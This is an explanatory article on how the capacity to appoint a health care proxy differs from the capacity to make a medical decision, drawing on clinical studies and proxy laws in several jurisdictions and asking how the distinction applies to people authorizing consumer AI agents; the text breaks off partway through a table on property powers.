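# Capacity to appoint a proxy and capacity to decide, applied to AI agents

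## What is the difference between appointing and deciding?

Some patients who cannot make a medical decision can still choose who will make it for them. For example, a woman of 75 with diabetes and dementia is in hospital with gangrene in her left foot. The surgeon recommends amputating the leg below the knee and explains why. A few minutes later she cannot say what the operation is for, and she insists that the foot is only bruised. But when the doctor asks who should decide, she immediately names her daughter, explaining that her daughter visits every day and knows how she likes to live. The next morning she gives the same answer for the same reason.

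The foot and the operation come from a case in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007), a guide for physicians. The patient in that case is less confused than the one in this example. She refuses the amputation because she feels she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact, and her doctor has to judge whether she is competent to refuse. This example adds the daughter, so the doctors must separately judge whether a woman who cannot decide about the amputation can choose who decides for her.

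The answer matters because a surgeon who lacks the patient's valid consent must normally get it from somebody else. That may be a proxy, someone the patient has chosen. Patients usually appoint a proxy through a durable power of attorney for health care, called "durable" because it stays in force after the patient loses capacity. If the patient has chosen nobody, a default surrogate named by law decides. Appelbaum gives the usual American order as spouse, adult children, parents, siblings and then other relatives. If the woman left her husband years ago but never divorced him, he rather than the daughter would decide about her leg under that order.

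Navin, Wasserman and colleagues (2021) write in *Who should get to choose their surrogates?* that when a hospital team finds that a patient lacks capacity and sees no document naming a proxy, it routinely turns to the family or the courts. They think this is sometimes wrong, because nobody has checked whether the patient could still name someone.

### What capacity means

*Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults* (Moye and Marson, 2007) defines capacity as a yes-or-no judgment, by a clinician or other professional, about whether a person can perform a specific task or make a specific decision. Early in the twentieth century, a diagnosis, perhaps with a general impression of the patient's mental state, was enough for a finding of incapacity. Clinicians now assess whether the person can make the particular decision she faces. HIGN's guide for nurses, *Decision Making in Older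 Adults with Dementia*, gives the example of a patient who can state preferences about her daily care but cannot make a complex treatment choice.

Capacity can also change over time. Fever, sedation or lack of oxygen can remove it temporarily, so Appelbaum advises doctors to examine a patient at least twice, if possible, before concluding that she lacks it. Some writers use "competence" for a court's ruling and "capacity" for a clinician's finding. Appelbaum uses the two interchangeably because, he says, neither doctors nor lawyers stick to the distinction.

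To judge capacity to decide, clinicians look for four abilities. Appelbaum and Grisso (1988), in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, gave an influential early statement of them, and a current clinical sheet from Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC, 2026) still requires all four:

- Understanding means grasping what the doctor has explained, including the alternatives and the option of no treatment. A patient shows it by saying in her own words that the tissue in her foot has died and that the surgeon wants to remove it before infection spreads.
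- Appreciation means accepting that the information applies to oneself. A patient who can recite the dangers of gangrene but maintains that her own black toes are a bruise understands without appreciating.
- Reasoning means comparing the options in the light of what one cares about. "I would sooner lose the leg than miss my grandson's wedding" is reasoning, and so is the opposite conclusion with a reason behind it, because the test concerns how the patient gets to her choice and leaves her free to make one that others find unreasonable.
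- Expressing a choice means stating a preference and holding to it. A patient who agrees to surgery at breakfast, refuses at noon and agrees again by evening may lack this ability if her illness is what drives the reversals.

None of this settles the threshold, which is how much of each ability a patient needs and how sure the assessor must be that the patient has it. Appelbaum holds that only people at the very bottom of the range should count as incompetent, but says that in practice the test gets stricter as the likely consequences get worse. Some commentators object to this "sliding scale", but he defends it as sensible policy. He would require a relatively high level of performance from the woman who refuses the amputation, since she may die as a result.

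Findings of incapacity are also less reliable than they look on a patient's chart. In one study that Appelbaum cites, five physicians watched videotaped assessments and agreed about the patients' competence no more often than chance. Agreement rose to a moderate level when physicians used specific legal standards. Moye and Marson report that, of the four abilities, clinicians agree most about understanding and least about appreciation. So a doctor's finding that the woman with the bruised foot cannot decide rests partly on a less reliable judgment, the one about appreciation. There is little doubt in her case, though, because she lost the explanation within minutes and does not believe that she is ill, which leaves her nothing to reason about.

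### Deciding, instructing, appointing

The woman might try to do three things about her leg. She might make the decision herself, by accepting or refusing the operation. She might instruct, which means giving directions that bind whoever acts for her later. Or she might appoint a delegate and leave the decision to that person.

She cannot do the first, for the reasons just given. Instructing requires no decision today, but it takes most of the same abilities and some foresight. The typical medical instruction is a living will, a document that accepts or refuses treatments in advance. To write "no amputation, even if I would die without it", a person has to imagine a condition she may not yet be in, understand what the treatment would do about it, and apply her values to the result. The woman cannot do that even for the condition she is in now. According to HIGN, a patient with advanced dementia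 may be able to appoint a health care proxy but unable to complete a living will. According to Appel (2022), in *Reconsidering Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy*, the psychiatrists Scott Kim and Paul Appelbaum acknowledged that giving advance instructions about taking part in medical research would require a higher standard of capacity than naming someone to decide about it.

The woman does not need the capacity to give instructions in order to express wishes, because wishes inform a decision but, unlike instructions, do not determine it. She may say that she hates hospitals or wants to be at home with her cat, and a good delegate will give such remarks weight. HIGN advises staff to ask the decision-maker what the patient would say if she could join the discussion.

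The patient does rather well at appointing. Navin and colleagues ask for a consistent preference for a particular person and an understanding that this person will make decisions for the patient. She has named her daughter on two successive days, and she knows that her daughter will be the one who decides. Their journal article, *The capacity to designate a surrogate is distinct from decisional capacity* (2022), adds that such patients can often give some kind of justification for their choice, and she has given one.

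For research, Appel recounts, Kim and Appelbaum proposed a stricter standard. A person who appoints a proxy should understand the key issues about the nature of the research, apply them to herself, name someone, and explain why. If the same standard applied in clinical care, the woman would probably fail it, because she cannot apply the facts to herself. A 2013 proposal by Jennifer Moye and colleagues, which Appel also describes, is closer to Navin's. It requires the patient to understand what it means to give another person authority over her health care, in view of her own present or future incapacity, and to express a consistent choice. Whether the woman would pass depends on how much awareness of her own decline this understanding requires. Appel prefers a lower standard in the clinic than in research, since a patient can benefit directly from having the best person decide for her.

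These differences reflect a disagreement about what kind of act appointing is. One view treats it as a simple decision, to be tested for the usual four abilities at a lower threshold. Navin and colleagues reject that view. They hold that choosing a surrogate is about identification, relationship, affect and trust, and that a person can do it well without understanding her illness or the choices her surrogate will face. "Because I love her" is a good reason for choosing a daughter as surrogate, though a poor one for preferring one operation to another. Their position also explains why the woman could face an easier test for appointing her daughter than for deciding about the amputation. The sliding scale explains this badly. The daughter may authorize the amputation or refuse it, so the stakes of appointing her are about as high as the stakes of the decision itself, and a test based on stakes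 alone would be about as strict for both.

The journal article makes an ethical argument and reports no data of its own, but it relies on the claim that complex reasoning from means to ends is among the first abilities lost in dementia. The review by Moye and Marson supports this only in part. Declining reasoning accounted for the loss of capacity over time, but understanding was the most impaired ability when researchers compared people with dementia against normal scores, and even Navin's modest test requires some understanding. However, those studies measured how well people understood diagnoses and treatment options, which are much harder to keep in mind than "My daughter will decide", and Moye and Marson suspect that the methods rely too heavily on verbal recall. Finding out how many people can understand that simpler statement requires testing the capacity to appoint directly, as *Preservation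 of the Capacity to Appoint a Proxy Decision Maker* (Kim, Karlawish and colleagues, 2011) did with people who have Alzheimer's disease.

### What people now delegate to AI agents

Until recently, the delegate in a case like this could only be a human being. In late 2026, ordinary consumers can also hand tasks to an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that takes actions for its user. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a line of agents called "dots" on 29 September. The Japanese edition of its launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes a dot as an always-on assistant with its own computer in the cloud and connections to more than 4,000 apps. By 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use one worldwide. In OpenAI's examples, a dot detects an increase in the internet bill and looks for a better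 deal, watches for apartments within a budget, or finds that a television the user bought has dropped in price and requests a refund once the user approves. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* adds scheduling meetings and arranging travel, and reports that Muse, a rival product from Meta, also handles email.

Most of this is the companies' own account of their products, and people may use them less than it suggests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that Muse has more than 10 million users, but also that DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from AI agents and that Amazon has blocked Muse from its site.

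A user authorizes a dot piece by piece. She connects her apps and can save passwords that the dot uses to sign in to websites. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that the AI model never receives these passwords. When the dot has no assigned task, it may continue researching in the background, but it can only read, not send messages or change anything. Some approval rules are built in, and users can write others, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Payment works through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November for a limited number of subscribers in the United States. The user adds a credit card once, then approves each purchase with her face or fingerprint after seeing the items and the total. OpenAI expects to let users eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on the amount, category or period, according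 to TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now buy things for you with your credit card*.

All three acts from the hospital have counterparts here, although none of these sources makes the comparison. A user who reviews a shopping basket and approves it with her thumbprint is deciding, and the dot has only prepared the order. If she tells it to spend up to $200 a month on groceries, she is instructing. If she gives it access to her mailbox and accounts and asks it to take care of things, she is doing something that at least looks like appointing. The products seem to be moving from having users decide towards having them appoint. The Indian Express observes that dots work best with broad access to a user's data, apps and accounts, and one heading on OpenAI's Japanese page presents the dot as the user's *bunshin*, or second self.

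Most people who authorize an AI agent could request their own refund. They delegate to save time, and their capacity is not in doubt. The hospital case becomes relevant when the user could not validly make the underlying decision herself, for instance because she has dementia and no longer follows her bank statements. Moye and Marson point out that a caregiver in that situation may take over the bills and investments without any formal finding or appointment. A dot could take on the same role in the same way. According to The Indian Express and TechRadar, ChatGPT Wallet requires users to be at least 18 and to have a Pro subscription and an eligible American card. None of these conditions concerns what the user understands.

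The first question is whether authorizing an AI agent is enough like appointing a trusted proxy for the reasoning about the daughter to apply. The second is whether a lower threshold suits a delegate whose judgment the principal (the person for whom the delegate acts) cannot inspect. Even if the answer to the first is yes, the answer to the second may be no. The woman in the hospital cannot check her daughter's judgment about surgery either, but she has had decades to learn what her daughter is like, and on Navin's account that knowledge, and the affection that goes with it, make her choice a good one. Few published works address either question directly, so much of the answer must be inferred from the clinical evidence and the law on appointing people.

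## How many people who cannot decide can still appoint someone?

The main clinical evidence is a 2011 study of 188 people with Alzheimer's disease. Kim and colleagues found that 38% of those who could not validly consent to a drug trial could still appoint someone to decide about research for them, as could 55% of those who could not validly consent to a riskier trial involving brain surgery. Both figures depend on how hard the researchers made the tasks and on who judged the answers.

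### How the researchers tested it

The researchers asked participants about two imaginary trials. In the first, chance would determine who received a new drug. In the second, surgeons would implant cells in the brains of some people and perform a sham operation on the others. The researchers also asked about appointing a proxy to decide about taking part in research.

The researchers tested the capacity to consent with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, a structured interview that covers the usual four abilities. They designed their own interview, the Capacity to Appoint a Proxy Assessment, to test whether people could appoint someone.

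In the lecture slides *Research Involving Adults With Impaired Decision-Making Capacity*, Kim says that researchers can measure each ability reliably, but that law and ethics give virtually no guidance on how to turn those measurements into a yes-or-no judgment of capacity. The study therefore had five experienced psychiatrists independently watch the recorded interviews and judge whether each participant was capable of each task. The majority view counted as the verdict.

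| Task | People with a verdict | Capable, by majority |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a research proxy | 188 | 116 (61.7%) |
| Consent to the drug trial | 181 | 75 (41.4%) |
| Consent to the surgical trial | 186 | 29 (15.6%) |

The first row gives 116 on the assumption that the published 61.7% refers to all 188 participants. Forty of the 106 people who could not consent to the drug trial could appoint a proxy, as could 86 of the 157 who could not consent to the surgical trial.

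The second share is higher because the surgical trial was harder to consent to. The group that failed had 51 more people in it, and the number in that group who could appoint rose by 46. The participants and their capacity to appoint were the same in both comparisons. The share of people who cannot decide but can still appoint therefore rises with the difficulty of the decision. On the easier trial, most of those who failed (66 of 106) could not appoint a proxy either.

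Published accounts differ on how many people could consent. MDedge's *Have the conversation early*, a news report on a talk by Kim, gives 82 of 188 for the drug trial and 31 of 188 for the surgical trial. Kim's slides give 75 of 181 for the drug trial. The reporter probably subtracted the 106 incapable people from all 188 participants, which would count seven people without a verdict as capable. Two people had no verdict for the surgical trial, so the same method would give 31 instead of 29.

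The trials were imaginary, so nobody risked an operation or gained authority over a participant. People might take more care over a real appointment, or do worse when frightened and in pain. Still, people with Alzheimer's disease do not answer hypothetical questions at random. In an earlier study that Kim describes, 85% of 34 people with the disease were willing to have blood drawn for research, but only 21% would join a study involving brain surgery. In a comparison group of 14 people without the disease, 21% would also join the surgical study. The groups differed over a drug trial: all 14 people in the comparison group would have joined, but only 65% of the patients.

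### Could anyone consent but not appoint?

If appointing a proxy were just an easier version of deciding, everyone who could consent to a trial could also appoint a proxy. Anyone who could consent but not appoint would be an exception. We can use the totals to estimate roughly how many exceptions there could have been.

Of the 116 people who could appoint, 40 were among those unable to consent to the drug trial. The other 76 must have come from the 75 who could consent and the seven who had no verdict. That leaves the following possibilities:

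| Drug trial | Could appoint | Could not appoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could consent | 69 to 75 | 0 to 6 | 75 |
| Could not consent | 40 | 66 | 106 |
| No verdict on consent | 1 to 7 | 0 to 6 | 7 |
| Total | 116 | 72 | 188 |

So between zero and six people could consent to the drug trial but not appoint a proxy. For the surgical trial, the same calculation gives at most one person out of 29. Starting from MDedge's figure of 82 gives exactly six people for the drug trial. Readers may mistake this for a real finding, but all six could be people whose capacity to consent was never settled by the panel.

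Even six real exceptions would be weak evidence that appointing a proxy is a different kind of act from deciding. Of the 75 people the panel found capable of consenting to the drug trial, 20 passed by three votes to two. A borderline participant could pass one task and fail the other because one psychiatrist changed their vote.

Even if everyone who could consent to a trial could also appoint a surrogate, that would not prove that appointing is just an easier kind of deciding. *The capacity to designate a surrogate is distinct from decisional capacity* argues that choosing a surrogate draws on a separate ability. If so, people well enough to consent would presumably do well on that too, since most of their abilities are intact.

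A better test would be to study people whose illness affects their relationships more than their grasp of medical facts. Alzheimer's disease, for example, can cause delusions as well as memory loss. Suppose a man with the disease easily understands the explanation of a drug trial but is wrongly convinced that his wife is poisoning him, and appoints a neighbour for that reason. He might be able to consent to the trial but not to make a valid appointment.

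*Neuropsychological Correlates of Capacity Determinations in Alzheimer Disease* (Palmer and colleagues, 2012) examined which mental abilities predicted five psychiatrists' verdicts on capacity. The study gave 77 people with the disease a standard dementia test, the Mattis Dementia Rating Scale. Two parts of the test predicted both the capacity to appoint a proxy and the capacity to consent to the drug trial. One was conceptualization, which includes seeing what two things have in common. The other was initiation and perseveration, which concerns starting a task and moving on without getting stuck. Memory predicted only the capacity to consent to the surgical trial.

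This result favours the view that appointing is an easier form of deciding, at least as these psychiatrists judged it, because appointing and the simpler consent task drew on the same abilities. But the study does not independently confirm Kim's, because it used the same two interviews and Grantome, a database of research grants, lists both papers under one grant. With only 77 participants, it could also have missed a modest effect of memory on appointing.

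The result about memory matters for the woman with gangrene, who forgot the surgeon's explanation within minutes but named her daughter on two successive days. If she loves and trusts her daughter, she can make the same choice each time someone asks, without remembering her earlier answer.

### How much depends on the judge

The five psychiatrists in Kim's study often disagreed. On the drug trial, they were unanimous about 81 of the 181 participants, split four to one over 59, and split three to two over the other 41. Agreement between pairs of psychiatrists ranged from 0.17 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

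The interviews don't establish that a majority is the correct standard, and a different voting rule would have changed the results a great deal. Under the majority rule, 41% of participants counted as capable of consenting to the drug trial. Requiring votes from all five psychiatrists would have lowered that to 14% (25 people), and requiring only one vote would have raised it to 69% (125 people). For the surgical trial, 29 people were judged capable by a majority, but only seven by all five psychiatrists.

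Larger groups of judges also disagree. Kim's slides describe a study in which 52 psychiatrists watched one recorded interview with a man who had Alzheimer's disease. Thirty-one thought he was capable of consenting to a drug trial and 21 did not, and only 14 of the 52 were definite either way. The researchers had chosen him as a borderline case, but Kim says that such cases are not uncommon. Judgments may vary even more in practice. When Karlawish and colleagues surveyed 30 Alzheimer's research centres in 2002, the centres' estimates of how many of their own research participants were capable ranged from none to all.

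Palmer and colleagues found a likely reason the psychiatrists disagreed. Patients' conceptualization predicted the judgments of the more lenient psychiatrists, while patients' memory predicted those of the stricter ones. So a forgetful patient who can still handle ideas may pass or fail depending on who examines her. Palmer and colleagues suggest clearer guidance on how much short-term memory should count.

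The basic finding holds despite the disagreement, since the same panel judged both tasks and found many more people capable of appointing than of consenting. The exact shares are less certain. The 38 percent figure depends on two sets of majority verdicts, one on who could not consent and another on who among them could appoint. There is little reason to expect psychiatrists to agree more closely about appointing, which they assess less often and for which the researchers had to design a new interview.

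### What a clinician might ask

Kim's participants were choosing someone to decide about research, but a doctor who wants to know whether the woman with gangrene can appoint her daughter needs questions suited to a hospital. Appel reports that Kim and Appelbaum wrote in 2006 that there was "virtually no literature" on the capacity to appoint a proxy. One earlier exception was *Decision-making capacity to execute a health care proxy* (2000), in which Mezey and colleagues developed and tested guidelines for judging this capacity in nursing-home residents.

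Moye, Sabatino and Brendel (2013), in *Evaluation of the Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy*, addressed patients who come into care without having appointed anyone. A clinician might turn their criteria, those of Navin and colleagues and Kim and Appelbaum's stricter standard for research into questions like these:

| Criteria | Possible questions |
|---|---|
| Kim and Appelbaum (research) | What are the researchers trying to find out? How would taking part affect you? Would you want someone to decide about it for you? Who, and why that person? |
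| Moye and colleagues (treatment) | What would it mean to let someone else make medical decisions for you? Why might you need that, now or later? Whom would you choose? |
| Navin and colleagues (treatment) | What does the person who decides for you do? Whom do you want? |

For Moye's and Navin's criteria, the clinician would also ask for the name again later, to check that the choice is consistent.

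More people would presumably pass Navin's questions than Kim and Appelbaum's, since there is less to understand. If so, a study of the same 188 people using Navin's criteria would have found more than 116 able to appoint a proxy, though we can only guess how many more. A patient who names her son every day would still fail the shorter test if she thought he was only going to drive her home.

The shorter test may leave out little that matters to people who appoint. In a later version of his lecture, Kim reports on 168 members of the public who took part in a deliberation session on dementia research. They were asked how much leeway a family member should have to go against their own preference about joining a study. For a drug trial, 57% would allow some leeway and another 20% complete leeway. Even for an experiment that transfers genes into the brain, 72% would allow at least some. Most were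 therefore willing, to some degree, to let a relative's judgment override their own preference. It seems odd to require a person with dementia to understand the details of a trial before she may do the same. But the participants did understand the trials when they answered, and some may have allowed leeway because they knew what they were agreeing to.

Appel points out that a lax standard may let a patient appoint the wrong person, while a demanding one may stop her from appointing the right one or delay her treatment. Navin and colleagues worry more about demanding standards, and Kim's results suggest that this concern matters in practice. If more than a third of the people who fail a consent test can appoint someone, a team that turns straight to the default surrogate will often pass over a patient who could have chosen her own, even though asking her takes only a few minutes.

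Veeva's *Capacity Assessment in Persons With Alzheimer's Disease* describes a French project to validate four questionnaires. Two concern a person's capacity to consent to treatment and to vote, and the other two concern the capacity to appoint a proxy for each. This design allows a comparison between two kinds of appointment, whereas Kim and his colleagues tested only one. Someone might be able to choose a person to make medical decisions but not understand what it means to hand over a vote.

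### From research volunteers to other patients and other delegates

Kim's percentages may not apply to everyone who lacks capacity. He gives "very rough estimates" that 30–40% of general hospital inpatients and 44–69% of nursing-home residents cannot make their own decisions. He also cites a review of 150 studies, covering nearly 800,000 people, in which only 37% had completed any kind of advance directive. Many patients must therefore lose capacity without naming a proxy, and it would be useful to know how many of them could still do so.

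Multiplying the figures would not give the answer, because they come from different kinds of patients and decisions. Many hospital patients lose capacity through delirium, a sudden confusion that can come and go, and others through psychosis or a stroke. These conditions may affect the ability to choose a person quite differently from Alzheimer's disease. An amputation is also easier to explain than a randomized trial with a sham operation, so a person who cannot follow the explanation of an amputation is probably more impaired than many who failed Kim's tests. Fewer than 38% of such patients might therefore be able to appoint someone, though a simpler test for appointing would raise the figure.

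Kim advises asking patients early. His slides conclude that a valid appointment is usually still possible after a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. That conclusion fits the overall figure of 62% better than it fits the group who had already lost the capacity to consent. According to MDedge, he also favours a "concurrent proxy", who starts by making decisions jointly with the patient and so learns her values. Kim warns that people with poor access to health care may be diagnosed too late to appoint anyone.

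None of these studies asked anyone to authorize software. The delegates were people the participants could name, which may explain part of the result. Someone with Alzheimer's disease who chooses her daughter draws on decades-old memories and feelings, which the disease usually spares longer than the ability to learn new things. To authorize an AI agent such as OpenAI's dot, she has to learn what it is, which of her accounts it can use and how to stop it. The surgical trial that Palmer and colleagues studied also involved a lot of unfamiliar information, and memory predicted who was capable of consenting to it. Authorizing an AI agent may therefore be closer in difficulty to consenting to that trial than to naming a daughter. Researchers could test this conjecture with Kim's design by asking the same people to appoint a relative to pay their bills and to authorize an AI agent to do so, then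 counting how many could do one but not the other.

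## What does the law ask of someone appointing a proxy?

The woman with gangrene could probably make her daughter her health care proxy in Ontario, British Columbia, Vermont and Utah, even though she cannot decide about the amputation. She might not be able to in Connecticut, because the wording of its law requires some understanding of health care decisions. The other four laws mainly require her to know something about her daughter.

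The British Columbia Law Institute's *Backgrounder no. 3* (2013) explains that the law has many tests of capacity, each fitted to a type of transaction or relationship. Ontario's *Substitute Decisions Act, 1992* has one for appointing a proxy for personal care, which covers health care, food, shelter, clothing, hygiene and safety. British Columbia's *Representation Agreement Act* (1996) and the Vermont Statutes, under *Advance Directives for Health Care, Disposition of Remains, and Surrogate Decision Making*, also contain such tests. So does the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law that each American state may adopt.

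These laws call the proxy an "attorney", a "representative" or an "agent", and an attorney in this sense doesn't have to be a lawyer. The table also includes several states with less detailed rules, as Appel described them in 2022. Some of these states may have changed their laws since then.

| Place | What a person needs in order to appoint a health care proxy |
|---|---|
| Ontario | Be able to understand whether the proposed proxy is genuinely concerned for her welfare, and appreciate that she may need that person to decide for her |
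| Uniform act, and Utah since January 2026 | Recognize the person she is appointing and understand the general nature of their relationship |
| Vermont | Have a basic understanding of what it means for someone else to make her health care decisions and of who would be appropriate, and be able to identify the person she wants |
| British Columbia | No fixed list. Factors include whether she wants a representative, whether she shows likes and dislikes, whether she knows the representative's choices may affect her, and whether she and the representative have a relationship of trust |
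| Utah until the end of 2025 | Understand the consequences of appointing that particular person |
| Connecticut | Be of sound mind and able to understand what health care decisions involve and what they can lead to |
| Michigan and Massachusetts | Be of sound mind and free of undue influence |
| California | Have the capacity to make a contract |
| New York | The law presumes every adult competent to appoint unless a court has ruled otherwise or appointed a guardian |

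### What the person must know about the proxy

In Ontario, the woman must be able to understand whether her daughter has "a genuine concern for the person's welfare". She can say that her daughter visits every day and knows how she likes to live, which is good evidence of this ability. The appointment does not depend on her being right about her daughter, and people with excellent memories misjudge their relatives too.

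She must also appreciate that she may need her daughter to make decisions for her. It is less certain that she does, because she thinks her foot is only bruised. A strict assessor might conclude that someone who denies being ill cannot see why she would need a proxy. But the wording requires only that she "may need" one, so she does not have to accept that she needs one today. She also readily named her daughter when the doctor asked who should decide.

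To make a care decision herself, she would have to understand the relevant information and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. She cannot do that for the amputation. Ontario's Act expressly provides that her appointment of a proxy is still valid if she could meet the separate test for appointing one when she signed.

The uniform act requires even less. The woman must recognize her daughter, understand the general nature of their relationship, and be willing and able to communicate her decision, with help if she needs it. The official comment gives the example of a patient who wants an adult child to make health care decisions and knows that appointing the child would allow this. If the patient is unable to understand the risks and benefits of particular treatments, he could lack the capacity to give instructions but still have the capacity to appoint.

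The patient in the comment understands more than the text of the act seems to require, because he knows that his child will make decisions for him. The text mentions only the child's identity and the relationship. Under a literal reading, a patient might qualify to appoint her son if she recognizes him but thinks he will only drive her home. "Relationship" more naturally means the existing one, such as mother and son, though this result could be avoided by reading it as the one the appointment creates, between a patient and the person who decides for her. Clinicians would be wise to ask about both relationships.

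Under the uniform act, every adult is also presumed able to appoint a proxy until a court or a qualified professional finds otherwise. The professional must examine the patient, and her family members cannot make the finding. The act has a separate test for each task, so a doctor who finds that the woman cannot decide about the amputation has not yet found that she cannot appoint her daughter. A hospital team that turns straight to the default surrogate would overlook the presumption that she can appoint a proxy.

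Vermont has separate tests for the capacity to make a health care decision and the capacity to appoint a proxy. The first requires a basic understanding of the diagnosis and of the benefits, risks and alternatives. The second requires a basic understanding of what it means for someone else to make health care decisions and of who would be appropriate, but it does not define "appropriate". Moye and colleagues, quoted in the Spectrum Institute's *Capacity to Name a Health Care Proxy*, suggest someone who knows the patient's values, is willing to act, and has a social rather than a professional relationship with her. The daughter easily fits that description.

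### What changed in Utah

The 1993 model law that the 2023 uniform act replaced had no test for appointing a proxy, according to Appel. Delaware was the first state to adopt the new act, and its version took effect on 30 September 2025, according to the Delaware General Assembly's *SB 93* (2025). Utah was second, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025). Oklahoma enacted a Uniform Health Care Decisions Act in May 2026, according to the blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026).

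Utah already had a test for appointing, and a more informative one. The Utah Commission on Aging's *Analysis of Substantive Differences* sets the old and new texts next to each other. Under the old law, a person had to understand the consequences of appointing a particular individual. If she could not make her own health care decisions, the assessor had to consider three further matters:

- whether she had expressed over time an intention to appoint the same person;
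- whether the choice fitted her past relationship with that person or, if it did not, whether there was a reasonable justification for the change;
- whether she expressed her choice at times and in places where she was best able to make and communicate decisions.

An assessor could learn much of this from visitors, old letters or the nurses' notes, without relying on the patient to explain herself. That would help a patient with dementia who knows whom she trusts but struggles to say why. It could also reveal that a patient suddenly changed her mind after a visit from a relative who wants control.

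The Utah Legislature's *Health Care Decisions Act Amendments* (2025) repealed the section containing these factors and deleted the old definition. The Utah Code's *Capacity* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, repeats the uniform act's test almost word for word. The Utah Code's *Transitional provision* (2025) applies the new chapter to documents signed before that date as well. The capacity section no longer directs clinicians to ask whether a choice is steady and in character, but they still can, and the answers remain good evidence that the patient recognizes the person and understands the relationship.

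### What the care tests have in common

Ontario, Vermont, British Columbia, the uniform act and Utah's old law all let a person appoint a proxy without understanding her diagnosis or any treatment. She needs to know about the human being she is appointing and, under most of these laws, that the proxy will be making decisions. This is close to the test Navin and colleagues propose, though several of the laws predate their proposal.

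The laws differ in which facts about the proxy matter. Under the uniform act, a person need only know who the proxy is and how the two of them are related. A man could meet that test by naming a brother who he knows doesn't care about him. In Ontario, he would also have to be able to understand whether his brother cares what happens to him. British Columbia's factors include whether the relationship is in fact one of trust, which an assessor may be able to observe even if the man cannot describe it. Utah's old factors concerned the history of the relationship.

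None of these tests deals well with the person who is passed over. A man with Alzheimer's disease might appoint a neighbour because he wrongly believes that his wife is poisoning him. He recognizes the neighbour and knows that they are friends, so he meets the uniform act's test. He may also meet Ontario's, because he may be able to see that the neighbour is concerned for him. Utah's old factors might have exposed the false belief, because the assessor would have asked why he had turned from his wife to someone else.

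Appel describes an approach that might also catch it, although no American jurisdiction has adopted this approach. Courts test whether someone can make a will partly by asking whether she knows who would naturally expect to inherit. A similar rule for proxies would require the patient to know who would normally decide for her. But the man might know that his wife would normally decide, so the test would work only if the assessor also asked why he had rejected her.

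### Why instructions require more

The easier test applies only to choosing the proxy. In Ontario, an instruction to the proxy about a decision is valid only if the principal had the capacity to make that decision herself when she signed the document. Suppose the woman signs a page that names her daughter and adds "no amputation". The appointment may be valid and the instruction invalid. Her daughter could then consent to the operation, though she could still treat the instruction as evidence of what her mother wants.

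This rule applies to each decision separately. The woman may be unable to give instructions about the amputation but able to give them about what she eats or wears. The uniform act similarly requires a person who gives an instruction to understand its nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits of the choices in it. Its drafters add that someone may be able to give some instructions but not others.

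The uniform act has an unusually broad definition of an instruction, which includes a person's goals, preferences and wishes, whether written or spoken. "I want to be at home with my cat" could therefore count as an instruction about health care. She would have to understand the medical risks of staying at home, but these are far easier to grasp than the consequences of refusing a ventilator. The drafters' comment gives the example of a patient who can set goals for treatment but cannot choose between the therapies that might achieve them.

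Under Utah's old, cruder law, a person who could not make health care decisions could not give any instructions about them. She might still be able to appoint a proxy in one part of the state's form, but any preferences she wrote in the next part had no effect as a directive. The new test lets her give whichever instructions she can understand.

Ontario adds a stricter rule for clauses that permit force. A man who has repeated episodes of psychosis might want his sister to be able to have him taken to hospital and kept there, even if he objects at the time. He can put this in his power of attorney, but the clause takes effect only if he states that he understands it and a qualified assessor examines him within 30 days after he signs. The assessor must conclude that he is capable of personal care and of understanding the clause. The same conditions apply if he gives up his right to have a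 board review a finding that he is incapable. He would need to pass only the ordinary test to appoint his sister without such a clause.

### States that rely on sound mind, contract or a presumption

Many American statutes give assessors much less guidance. Michigan and Massachusetts require a "sound mind", but state statutes generally do not define the phrase and leave it to the courts, according to Appel. Such a statute gives a doctor little help in judging whether the woman has a sound mind. She recognizes her daughter but does not believe that she herself has gangrene, and either fact could be decisive.

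California requires someone appointing a proxy to have the capacity to contract, and Appel reports that Tennessee's courts have taken a similar approach. The fuller form of this test requires understanding the agreement's nature, effect and subject matter. It is unclear whether the subject matter here is the daughter's authority to decide, which the woman understands, or the medical care her daughter will be deciding about, which the woman does not understand.

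Connecticut's wording suggests the harder version, since it refers to the nature and consequences of health care decisions. Yet Appel concludes that no American jurisdiction applies the same standard to appointing as to deciding, and that every one that addresses the question suggests a lower standard for appointing. Connecticut's wording is consistent with this conclusion if it requires only a general idea of what such decisions involve. The woman may know that people can lose a leg or die depending on what they agree to in hospital, even though she cannot follow the facts about her own foot. If the statute instead requires her to understand the decision her daughter is about to make, appointing her daughter is almost as hard as making the decision herself.

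New York law presumes that every adult can appoint a proxy unless a court has found her incompetent or appointed a guardian for her. A psychiatrist's opinion alone does not seem to be enough to rebut this presumption, whereas under the uniform act a qualified professional's finding can be. The New York Center for Elder Law and Justice, as quoted by the Spectrum Institute, says a person with dementia needs only a "moment of clarity" to appoint a proxy. Appel is more cautious, because nobody knows whether a court would uphold an appointment by someone who was clearly incapacitated when she signed.

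Thomas Coleman, the Spectrum Institute's legal director, thinks naming a proxy is closer to making a contract than to giving informed consent. Even so, he argued in 2020 that California should pass a law like Utah's or Vermont's to give courts and assessors a clear lower threshold. Utah has since dropped the version he recommended.

### Why powers over money usually require more

The bills, refunds and purchases that people hand to an AI agent such as OpenAI's dot are mostly matters of property. For these, the test for a health care proxy is often the wrong comparison. Ontario has a separate and much longer test for a power of attorney over property:

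| The person must know or appreciate | Care | Property |
|---|---|---|
| About the proxy | Whether he is genuinely concerned for her welfare | That he could misuse his authority |
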